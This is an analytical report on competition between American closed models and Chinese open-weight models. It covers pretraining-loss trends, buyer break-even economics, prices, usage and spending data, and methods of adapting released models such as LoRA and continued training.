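The best evidence that American progress has sped up comes from OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The evaluation group METR analysed the figures in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A competitor that stayed six months behind would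 have trailed by 0.011 before the change and by 0.078 after it.

This does not necessarily mean that the pace of AI progress has increased sevenfold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting feedback. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Indexes of overall capability show no matching change in trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

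The speed-up could also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then got the benefits of two years of research all at once. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, and competitors could catch up. The data come from a single company and can't rule this out.

#### Whether a lead compounds

Some people expect a small lead to grow by itself, because labs use their best models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. A lab with a stronger model gets more help with this work, so it builds its next model sooner, and that model speeds up its research even more.

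METR looked for this effect at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

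The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, has another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were then too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's speed-up could be the same change a year later, which would make it a one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a method Chinese labs can also use. Epoch AI found faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

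AI is also still poor at some parts of research. In one test that METR published in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models did much better at coding, where a computer can check the answer. If people still have to decide which experiments are worth running, that will limit how much faster research can go.

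Even strong compounding would not necessarily lengthen the lag. If a Chinese lab gets as much research help from a model of a given quality as an American lab did, it will go through the same acceleration six months later, as in the first table, and only the score gap will grow. The lag will grow too only if the Chinese lab benefits less from an equally good model, for instance because it has too few chips to run the experiments the model suggests.

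#### What closed labs hold back

Chinese labs can learn from a closed model once it is on sale, even without its weights. They can see which tasks are now possible, use it to write their own code and, if they get around the restrictions, train on its answers. An American lab could prevent most of this by keeping its best model for its own research and selling a weaker one.

This would change what the published lags mean. Suppose the best American model on sale is three months ahead of the best open-weight model, which comes from a Chinese lab, and the American developer uses another model internally that is six months ahead of the one on sale. AISI or Epoch AI would report a lag of three months, when the Chinese lab was nine months behind. A shrinking lag could then mean that open-weight models were catching up, or only that American labs were waiting longer to release their models.

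## What buyers choose and what they pay

A model that trails the frontier by four to eight months is too weak for some jobs and adequate for others, depending on how serious the consequences of its mistakes are. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told the Associated Press that more than 90 per cent of people don't need Anthropic's best models. ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reports that he increasingly uses DeepSeek to look for business leads because it costs a few cents per million tokens and is "good enough".

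### When a weaker model is the better choice

A weaker model is the better choice when the money it saves exceeds the cost of its extra failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model costs $0.60 per task and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while an open-weight model costs $0.10 and succeeds 88 per cent of the time. Over 100 tasks, the open-weight model saves $50 and fails seven more times. The two models break even when seven failures cost $50, or about $7.14 each:

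break-even cost of a failure = (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.88) = $7.14

If a failure costs less than that, the buyer should choose the open-weight model. The table adds the expected cost of failures to the price of each task.

| Job | Cost of one failure | Closed model, total per task | Open-weight model, total per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents | $1 | $0.65 | $0.22 |
| Break-even | $7.14 | $0.96 | $0.96 |
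| Checking software for security flaws | $10,000 | $500.60 | $1,200.10 |

When a model puts a letter in the wrong folder, a clerk can move it in a minute or two. An insurer that sorts a million letters a year would save $430,000 with the open-weight model, and the closed lab would have to cut its price to 17 cents to win the work back. A missed security flaw is more serious because it may let a criminal into the buyer's network. If each missed flaw costs the buyer $10,000, the closed lab could charge $700 per task before the buyer had a reason to switch.

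The difference in success rates also varies with the job. In the US government tests described earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on school mathematics but was 39 percentage points behind on hacking challenges. With a 39-point gap and prices unchanged, the break-even cost of a failure drops from $7.14 to $1.28. A weaker model is therefore poorly suited to security work, where failures are more frequent and more expensive. Fine-tuning can narrow the gap on a particular job, which raises the break-even cost.

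A buyer who can detect failures at little cost can use both models. A program can try the open-weight model first, check the result, and send only the failed tasks to the closed model. In the example, that costs 10 cents for every task plus 60 cents for 12 tasks in every 100, or about 17 cents on average. If the closed model can do everything the open-weight one can, the buyer still gets 95 per cent of the tasks done, for less than a third of the closed model's price. This works for code that comes with automatic tests, or for invoices whose totals have to add up. It doesn't work well for security reviews, because a report that misses a flaw looks the same as a report on software that has none.

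Switching models also costs money. If moving the insurer's sorting system to another model took $100,000 of engineers' time, the insurer would need to sort about 230,000 letters to recover that cost. Ramakrishnan, who runs an AI insurance business, suggests in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (2026) that companies estimate this cost in engineer-weeks, since a working system often depends on one model's behavior in ways that nobody notices until the company replaces the model.

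An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* expects open models to eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests, leaving the other 5 per cent to OpenAI or Anthropic. That might not ruin the closed labs, because they would still collect half the money if each of these harder requests cost 19 times as much as an ordinary one.

### Prices

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Bank of Italy economist Taboga compared the prices of six leading models in July 2026. The table also shows the cost of running each model through all the tests in Artificial Analysis's index.

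| Model | Kind | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the full test | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
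| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Open-weight models are usually cheaper than closed ones, but their prices overlap a lot. Two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, cost less than the open-weight Kimi K3. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese models typically cost 10 to 20 per cent as much as foreign ones. GLM-5.2's output price was 15 per cent of Sol's, which fits that estimate, but Kimi K3's was 50 per cent.

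Moonshot charged almost seven times as much for K3 as DeepSeek had charged for R1, although any host could soon offer K3. DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

The price per token can also be misleading, because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job. K3 produced about 130 million tokens in the tests, twice as many as the median model. Its output price was half of Sol's, but the tests cost only 29 per cent less to run on K3 than on Sol. K3 was also the slowest of the six, which matters when an employee is waiting for the answer.

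Closed labs can respond by cutting prices or selling cheaper models, so a customer who wants to save money doesn't necessarily have to leave them. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists Sol's output at $20 per million tokens on 24 September, a third less than in July. If OpenAI cut its other charges for Sol by the same proportion, the full test would cost about $2,300, slightly less than K3 cost in July. OpenAI also sells Luna, a cheaper version of GPT-5.6, at $1.20 per million output tokens, about a quarter of what GLM-5.2 cost.

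### Downloads and derivatives

Many claims about the popularity of Chinese models rely on data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reported on 17 March that Chinese models had accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in the past year, more than those of any other country. Xinhua repeated the figure at the end of July, again with the words "in the past year", although it covers roughly the year before March.

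*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found a larger Chinese lead. It tracked about 1,500 leading language models and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models up to March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones, which gives China 56 per cent. Hugging Face's own figure is probably lower because it includes other kinds of models and the many that individuals upload. Xinhua also cites the People's Daily as reporting more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese language models, almost nine times *The ATOM Report*'s count from four months earlier. Downloads from other sites may account for some of the difference, but Xinhua doesn't explain how the figure was calculated.

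The Chinese lead comes mostly from Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. All other Chinese labs together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

Hugging Face counts any request to its servers for a model's files as a download. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 once and uses it a million times adds one download, while a testing program that fetches a small model every night adds 365 a year. About three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything from Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. The totals are therefore good evidence of which small models developers build with, but very weak evidence of how many companies have replaced Claude with Kimi K3.

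Lambert and Brand try to correct for this by comparing each model with others of a similar size. Two large American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had far fewer than expected. The American position in large open-weight models may be better than it looks from total downloads.

Derivatives are a somewhat better sign of serious interest than downloads, since they take more effort to make. The number of Qwen derivatives depends on what one counts. In March, Hugging Face reported more than 113,000 for the Qwen family and over 200,000 for all models with a Qwen tag. The analyst firm Constellation Research cites a later Hugging Face report of 151,448 derivatives, with an increase of 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026.

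Lambert and Brand use a stricter definition, which excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. Even by this definition, 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen and 11 per cent on Meta's Llama. Qwen is therefore still the most popular starting point, but a student's experiment counts the same as a bank's fraud detector in this count.

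### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, the marketplace where Willison found seven companies selling Kimi K3, publishes usage figures. According to the state-run Global Times, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens there from 3 to 9 August 2026, and American models processed 9.17 trillion. The latest version of DeepSeek V4 Flash alone processed 9.39 trillion, more than all the American models in the count combined.

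The American total looks too low. Global Times reports that it rose 109 per cent in a week, which implies about 4.4 trillion tokens the week before. But Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 13.19 trillion in the week of 20 July. Their traffic is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds and then doubled. More likely, Global Times added up only the models near the top of the ranking, so the total jumped when another American model entered the list.

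Taboga's estimates cover the whole platform and still show a dramatic change.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four US labs, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The American labs' share hardly changed in the year after R1 and then fell sharply within six months. Use of their closed models almost tripled in that time, but use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. Most of that other use is of Chinese open-weight models, though it also includes American open-weight models and closed models from other companies. Yicai Global reports that by 11 October, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones for 24 weeks in a row.

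OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI buyers. Many are software developers, and about half of the tokens that OpenRouter sorts by purpose are for programming, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). A company that is happy with one provider also has little reason to pay OpenRouter's fee. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), which uses detailed records up to April 2026, found that the average account had used more than five models and that seven in ten accounts used at least two providers.

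OpenRouter is also small. Borri and colleagues estimate that it handled about 2 per cent of the world's tokens in spring 2026. It processed roughly 100 trillion tokens in May, while Google alone processed 3.2 quadrillion, or 32 times as many. OpenRouter has grown quickly since then, to 164 trillion tokens a week in October, so its share may now be larger.

The closed-model use that OpenRouter misses is mostly direct sales, such as ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions and companies' contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter also misses open-weight models that companies run on their own machines, and nobody has a good estimate of how much they are used. Direct sales probably account for more use, because running a big model privately takes expensive hardware and skilled staff.

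Even on OpenRouter, a token isn't a fixed amount of work. K3 would get about twice the traffic of a typical model for doing the same jobs because it writes more. Agents also raise token counts by repeatedly sending the same instructions and files. Borri and colleagues found that agents' share of all tokens rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026.

### The claim that closed models have 80 per cent

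In July 2026, Ramakrishnan, citing a Linux Foundation analysis, wrote that closed models had roughly 80 per cent of usage on OpenRouter and 96 per cent of revenue. That month, the four big American labs had 23 per cent of the traffic.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, November 2025) found that open models averaged 21 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Frank Nagle is the Linux Foundation's chief economist. In one week in September, closed models brought in $4.2 million through OpenRouter and open models brought in $142,000. Anthropic earned $2.7 million that week, while DeepSeek, the most successful developer of open models, earned $76,000.

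The figures conflict mainly because they come from different years. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's own study, also found that closed models averaged about 70 per cent of traffic in 2025, although Chinese open-weight models reached almost 30 per cent in some weeks. Ramakrishnan's 80 per cent was accurate for the summer of 2025 but badly out of date a year later. The figures also cover different categories, as Nagle and Yue compare open models with closed ones, while Global Times compares Chinese models with American ones.

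The 96 per cent revenue figure is probably out of date as well, though closed models likely still earn most of the money. Nagle and Yue found that tokens from closed models cost about six times as much as tokens from open ones. If that ratio still held in July 2026, the four American labs, with 23 per cent of tokens, would have earned about 64 per cent of the revenue on OpenRouter.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source software, announced in July 2026 that open models have about a third of usage and 4 per cent of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report but gives the figures as 20 per cent and 4 per cent, which match Nagle and Yue's for 2025. Mozilla's announcement seems to combine a newer usage figure with an old revenue figure, which exaggerates how little open models earn.

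### Where the money goes

The best recent figures on spending come from the cloud company Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from live applications to AI labs. In July 2026, open-weight models handled 36 per cent of the gateway's tokens but accounted for only 8.6 per cent of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Anthropic's models handled 30 per cent of the tokens and accounted for 65 per cent of spending.

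Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so it ignores any discounts. It also counts only models served by DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight, which excludes Qwen, gpt-oss and copies of Kimi K3 on other companies' servers. Open-weight models' true share is therefore somewhat higher, but the missing models would have to be very popular to change the overall result.

Coding is the largest use on the gateway. DeepSeek processed almost a third of the coding tokens, while Anthropic collected more than four-fifths of the spending. This split matches the break-even example if developers use cheap models for routine changes and pay for the best model when a mistake would take hours to fix. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press about a similar arrangement for office work, with GLM-5.2 managing calendars, documents and email. Within days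 of K3's launch, he had switched to it for many daily tasks, which shows that an open-weight model can also take over some of the work that buyers pay more for.

DeepSeek took most of its new share from Google. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40 per cent in April to 11 per cent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1 per cent to about a quarter. The switch was largest in personal assistants, where mistakes usually do little harm. OpenAI kept more of this kind of business, and 85 per cent of the tokens it gained in July went to GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model. Cheap open-weight models seem to threaten cheap closed models more than they threaten Claude.

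Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* suggests that open-weight models may gain a large share of use well before they earn much revenue. The July data support this, but also show that the revenue may follow. From April to June, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11 to 29 per cent, while their share of spending stayed below 4 per cent. Their share of spending then more than doubled in a month. Over 90 per cent of that increase went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Open-weight labs can evidently charge more once their models are good enough for harder work.

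Chinese labs still earn little compared with American ones. Cynthia Zhang, an investor, told Yicai Global in October that their sales were growing rapidly but were unlikely to match those of OpenAI and Anthropic soon. Zhang gave no figure for overseas revenue. Taboga reports that Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026, but this includes Chinese customers, so its overseas revenue was smaller.

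Some of the foreign money goes to hosts. Zhang said that Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open-weight models for large businesses, had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. Fireworks mostly runs other people's models, yet it may be earning more than three times as much as Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, although some of its revenue may come from other models and services. Moonshot is trying to get some of this money back by charging large hosts under its K3 licence.

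Investors also treated K3 as a bigger problem for other Chinese labs than for the closed American ones. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Z.ai fell by 35 per cent and those in MiniMax by 17 per cent, while futures linked to OpenAI fell by 5 per cent and those linked to Anthropic by about 2 per cent. Taboga argues that Z.ai and MiniMax fell further because they sold something very similar to K3 and had no other large business to fall back on. But chip shares were also falling at the time, fighting between the United States and Iran had resumed, and the futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges where there may be few buyers. The large gap between Z.ai and Anthropic is suggestive, but three days of trading can't establish its cause.

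### Whether buyers were paying too much

Nagle and Yue found it puzzling that closed models dominated in 2025. Open models scored about 90 per cent as well on a test of graduate-level science questions and cost a sixth as much, yet they had only a fifth of the traffic. The researchers looked for cases in which someone used a closed model when an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks. They calculated that if all these users switched, average prices would fall by more than 70 per cent. Extrapolated to the whole market, that would have saved buyers $24.8 billion in 2025.

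Nagle goes further in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, saying that for most organisations the small difference in performance isn't worth paying six times as much. That depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a task takes 20,000 output tokens and GLM-5.2 fails on 10 more tasks in every 100 than Claude Opus 4.8. At July prices, ignoring input tokens, GLM-5.2 saves 41 cents per task, so Opus is the cheaper choice overall if each failure costs more than $4.12. That is about five minutes of work for an employee who costs $50 an hour, so paying six times as much for a slightly better model can make sense even for ordinary office work.

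This objection doesn't directly apply to the $24.8 billion, which counts only cases where the open model scored higher. But a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a higher success rate on a company's own tasks, and open-weight models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't observe everything buyers care about, such as switching costs, brand trust and reluctance to use foreign models. Taboga adds that banks, hospitals and public authorities often need a supplier they can hold liable, which a file of weights doesn't provide.

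Still, the events of 2026 suggest that Nagle and Yue were right that open models could win much more business. Developers on OpenRouter switched to open-weight models once better ones were available. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. On Vercel's gateway, where changing models takes one line of code, three-quarters of the larger teams shifted at least a tenth of their use between models from June to July. Anthropic nevertheless kept well over half of the spending, so many of these teams must have thought its models were worth the price.

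### What developers report

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers who were adding AI features to their applications. Ramakrishnan gives the number of respondents as 1,410, but SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives it as 1,494. Mozilla's announcement mentions only "950+ developers", probably because the comparison by company size uses answers from 954 professionals.

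| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Share of those users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |
| The same, in businesses with 2 to 50 employees | 53% | 54% |
| The same, in companies with over 1,000 employees | 57% | 73% |

Half of the developers used both kinds, 29 per cent used only open models and 21 per cent only closed ones. The production rates count developers with at least one live application, so they don't show how many projects succeeded. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all respondents who had each kind in production, about 40 per cent for open models and 45 per cent for closed ones.

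That difference is much smaller than in the spending data because the survey counts people. A developer who uses a small Qwen model to label a few emails counts as much as one whose company spends a million dollars a month on Claude.

Developers who used open models complained most often about deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure costs. Few complained about performance. SlashData concludes that better tools would help more than better models. This may be true for developers who already use open models, but those who found them too weak for a job probably chose a closed model instead, so their complaints would be missing.

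SlashData also argues that large companies could afford to solve the deployment problems, so the flat production rate must have another cause, such as immature tools. But large companies are more likely to have lawyers who want a supplier they can hold liable and security departments that object to Chinese models. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### What scientists choose

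Scientific papers provide a measure of model use that doesn't depend on tokens or on one company's customers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for the names of language models and trained software to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. The software also filtered out statements that an author had used ChatGPT to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

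Dunivin focuses on papers that used only one family of models, because papers that compare several families usually include both open and closed models. In 2023, 81 per cent of the single-family papers used OpenAI's GPT models. By the first half of 2026, that had fallen to 44 per cent, and an equal share used open-weight models. Qwen was used in 22 per cent, Llama in 9 per cent and DeepSeek in 3 per cent. Claude, which received most of the spending on Vercel's gateway, was used in only 4 per cent.

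Open weights are especially useful to researchers, who can keep a copy of the exact model and let others repeat the experiment years later. This is probably not the main reason for the increase, because it should have helped all open-weight models. Llama's share instead fell from 12 per cent in 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, and Mistral had less than 1 per cent.

Location mattered much more. After adjusting for factors such as research field, Dunivin estimates that 37 per cent of the 2026 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. The estimates for use of other open-weight models were 15 and 18.5 per cent, respectively. Papers from Chinese institutions made up a quarter of the 2026 sample but accounted for 44 per cent of the growth in open-weight use since 2023.

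The results also lag behind the market, because researchers may have chosen their models a year or more before publication. Few of the papers could have used GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and none could have used Kimi K3. The shift towards Qwen in science therefore began before the big change on OpenRouter, and it involved models that were further behind the frontier but small enough for a university to run.

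## How companies and countries adapt released models

Scientists who run a small Qwen model on a university's machines can retrain it, which they can't freely do with Claude or GPT. Adapting a model can range from writing a page of instructions in an afternoon to training it further with more computing power than the original developer used. The methods that need the least computing power, such as writing instructions, work just as well on closed models, so having the weights matters mostly for methods that need a lot.

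### Instructions and documents

The simplest way to adapt a model is to write better instructions. An insurer can put its rules for summarising claims at the top of every prompt, along with a few good summaries as examples. The weights stay the same, so this works with any model, and the insurer can change the rules in minutes. But the insurer pays for the extra tokens with every prompt. At $5 per million input tokens, 5,000 tokens of instructions cost 2.5 cents per claim, or $5,000 over 200,000 claims, although many hosts charge less for repeated text.

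Document retrieval gives a model information that wasn't in its training data. Software cuts an insurer's policies, for example, into short passages, and a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the software converts it into numbers the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt. An employee can replace an outdated policy without retraining the model and can check the answer against the retrieved passage. Retrieval fails when the software picks the wrong passage. It also doesn't improve the model's reasoning, so a model that can't work out how two clauses interact will still give a wrong answer when both are in the prompt.

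### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The insurer might collect 5,000 claim files with good summaries, plus a few hundred more for testing. The model is then trained to predict the text of the good summaries, using the same method as its original training. After a few passes through the examples, it usually follows the insurer's format without long instructions.

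Most of the money spent on adapting a model goes to people. If a clerk who costs $50 an hour spends ten minutes writing or correcting each summary, 5,000 summaries cost about $42,000. Computing costs far less. Three training passes through 5,000 examples of 11,000 tokens each, with a model of 32 billion weights, would take about 22 chip-hours, or $66 at $3 an hour. This assumes that training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token and that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. Engineers' time, failed attempts and testing can easily bring the total to $60,000.

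Memory is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software stores each weight, its next adjustment and a record of earlier adjustments. A model with 32 billion weights therefore needs about 512 gigabytes, or at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Low-rank adapters, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021 under the name LoRA, avoid most of this. The engineers freeze the original weights and train a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

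*W′* = *W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Training changes only *B* and *A*. The rank *r* is a small number, such as 16. A table of 5,120 by 5,120 contains 26.2 million weights, while *B* and *A* together contain 16 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 163,840, which is 160 times fewer.

At that ratio, an adapter for the 32-billion-weight model has 200 million weights. The frozen model takes up 64 gigabytes of memory and training the adapter takes about 3 more, so one large chip can be enough. The finished adapter is a file of about 0.4 gigabytes. The insurer can keep one copy of the model and swap in different adapters for claims, letters and fraud checks. An adapter is too small to store everything, so it is better at teaching the model a format or a narrow task than a whole new language.

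### When fine-tuning pays for itself

In the earlier break-even example, the closed model cost $0.60 per task and the open-weight model $0.10, with success rates of 95 and 88 per cent. If a failure costs $10, the closed model is the better choice, at $1.10 per task compared with $1.30. Now suppose the buyer spends $60,000 on fine-tuning, which raises the open-weight model's success rate to 93 per cent:

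0.10 + 0.07 × 10 = $0.80 per task

This is 30 cents less per task than the closed model, so the buyer recovers the $60,000 after 200,000 tasks. This break-even point is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Open-weight model, total per task | Closed model, total per task | Tasks to recover $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.80 | $1.10 | 200,000 |
| Fine-tuning only reaches 92% | $0.90 | $1.10 | 300,000 |
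| Closed lab cuts its price to $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.90 | 600,000 |
| Closed model improves to 98% | $0.80 | $0.80 | Never |
| A failure costs $30 | $2.20 | $2.10 | Never |

An insurer with 1,000 claims a day would need 200 days to recover the cost of fine-tuning, and a closed lab may well release a better or cheaper model in that time. Fine-tuning is therefore safest for companies with a lot of similar work. It also makes the open-weight model suitable for jobs where failures cost more, because the two models then break even at $25 per failure instead of $7.14.

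### Continued training

Teaching a model a new language or field usually requires continued pretraining, which repeats the first stage of training with billions of tokens of ordinary text, such as news, books or code, instead of a few thousand examples. The new text can weaken what the model already knew, so teams usually mix in some English and code.

The developers of one of Singapore's national models trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Under the same assumptions as before, this would take about 13,300 chip-hours and cost $40,000. Alibaba had trained the original on 36 trillion tokens, 360 times as many, which would cost over $14 million. Both cost estimates exclude staff, failed runs and the collection of the text.

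Continued training doesn't undo all of the original developer's decisions. A tokenizer trained on little Burmese text may split a Burmese sentence into several times as many tokens as an English one, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use in Burmese. Replacing the tokenizer requires retraining part of the model, so most teams keep the original.

### Compression

Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and compression rounds the weights to fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. Cursor used a version of this for its coding model, with an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, or about 4.5 bits per weight in total.

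Qwen3-32B takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025) advertises that Singapore's version of the model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which requires a compressed copy. Compression takes hours instead of weeks and usually does little harm at 8 bits. Errors grow as the number of bits falls and affect some tasks more than others, so a company should repeat its tests on the compressed model.

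### What closed providers let customers change

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune some of their closed models, and Amazon's cloud let them fine-tune Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version on its own servers, and the customer uses it through the API. For some models, OpenAI also let customers supply a program that grades the model's answers. Fine-tuning this way is much less work for customers than running the training themselves.

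Without the weights, the customer can't compress the model, run it on its own chips or move it to a cheaper host. It also can't train the model further on 100 billion tokens of Thai and Tamil, or check what the provider did during training. Providers have often limited customization to smaller or older models. When they retire a model, the customer also loses its own version of it.

Still, a buyer should compare an adapted open-weight model with an adapted closed one. If the provider's service raised the closed model's success rate from 95 to 97 per cent at the same price, the total cost would fall to $0.90 per task, only 10 cents more than for the fine-tuned open-weight model.

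### Cursor's coding model

The best-documented company case is Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose K2.5 after comparing possible base models on their coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently the company could run them.

Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. Then it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks in copies of the Cursor app, with the same tools customers' agents have. Cursor rewarded the model for solutions that worked and were well written, and penalised it for taking too long, especially on easy tasks.

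| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

The gain was largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Its tasks have short, vague descriptions and typically require changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the SWE-bench tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot had reported a score of 73.0 for the original K2.5 using Moonshot's own tools, so Composer 2 may have barely improved on that test. The gain is real for Cursor's customers, who use Cursor's tools, but a company that put Composer 2 into different software should expect a smaller one.

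Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), which means Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, which started from the same weights, Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's share at 85 per cent. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* therefore understates the work when it says that Cursor "just fine-tuned" Kimi. However, these percentages measure computing and don't show how much of either model's ability came from Moonshot.

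*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. On a harder version of CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 per cent, between Opus 4.7's scores at its default and maximum settings.

Moonshot's Kimi gave Cursor, now called Grok Build, a competitive model before Cursor had the means to train a large one from scratch. Cursor then moved away from Moonshot and trained its next model jointly with SpaceXAI, using trillions of tokens of data on how programmers and agents work in Cursor, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5*.

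### Singapore's mixed bases

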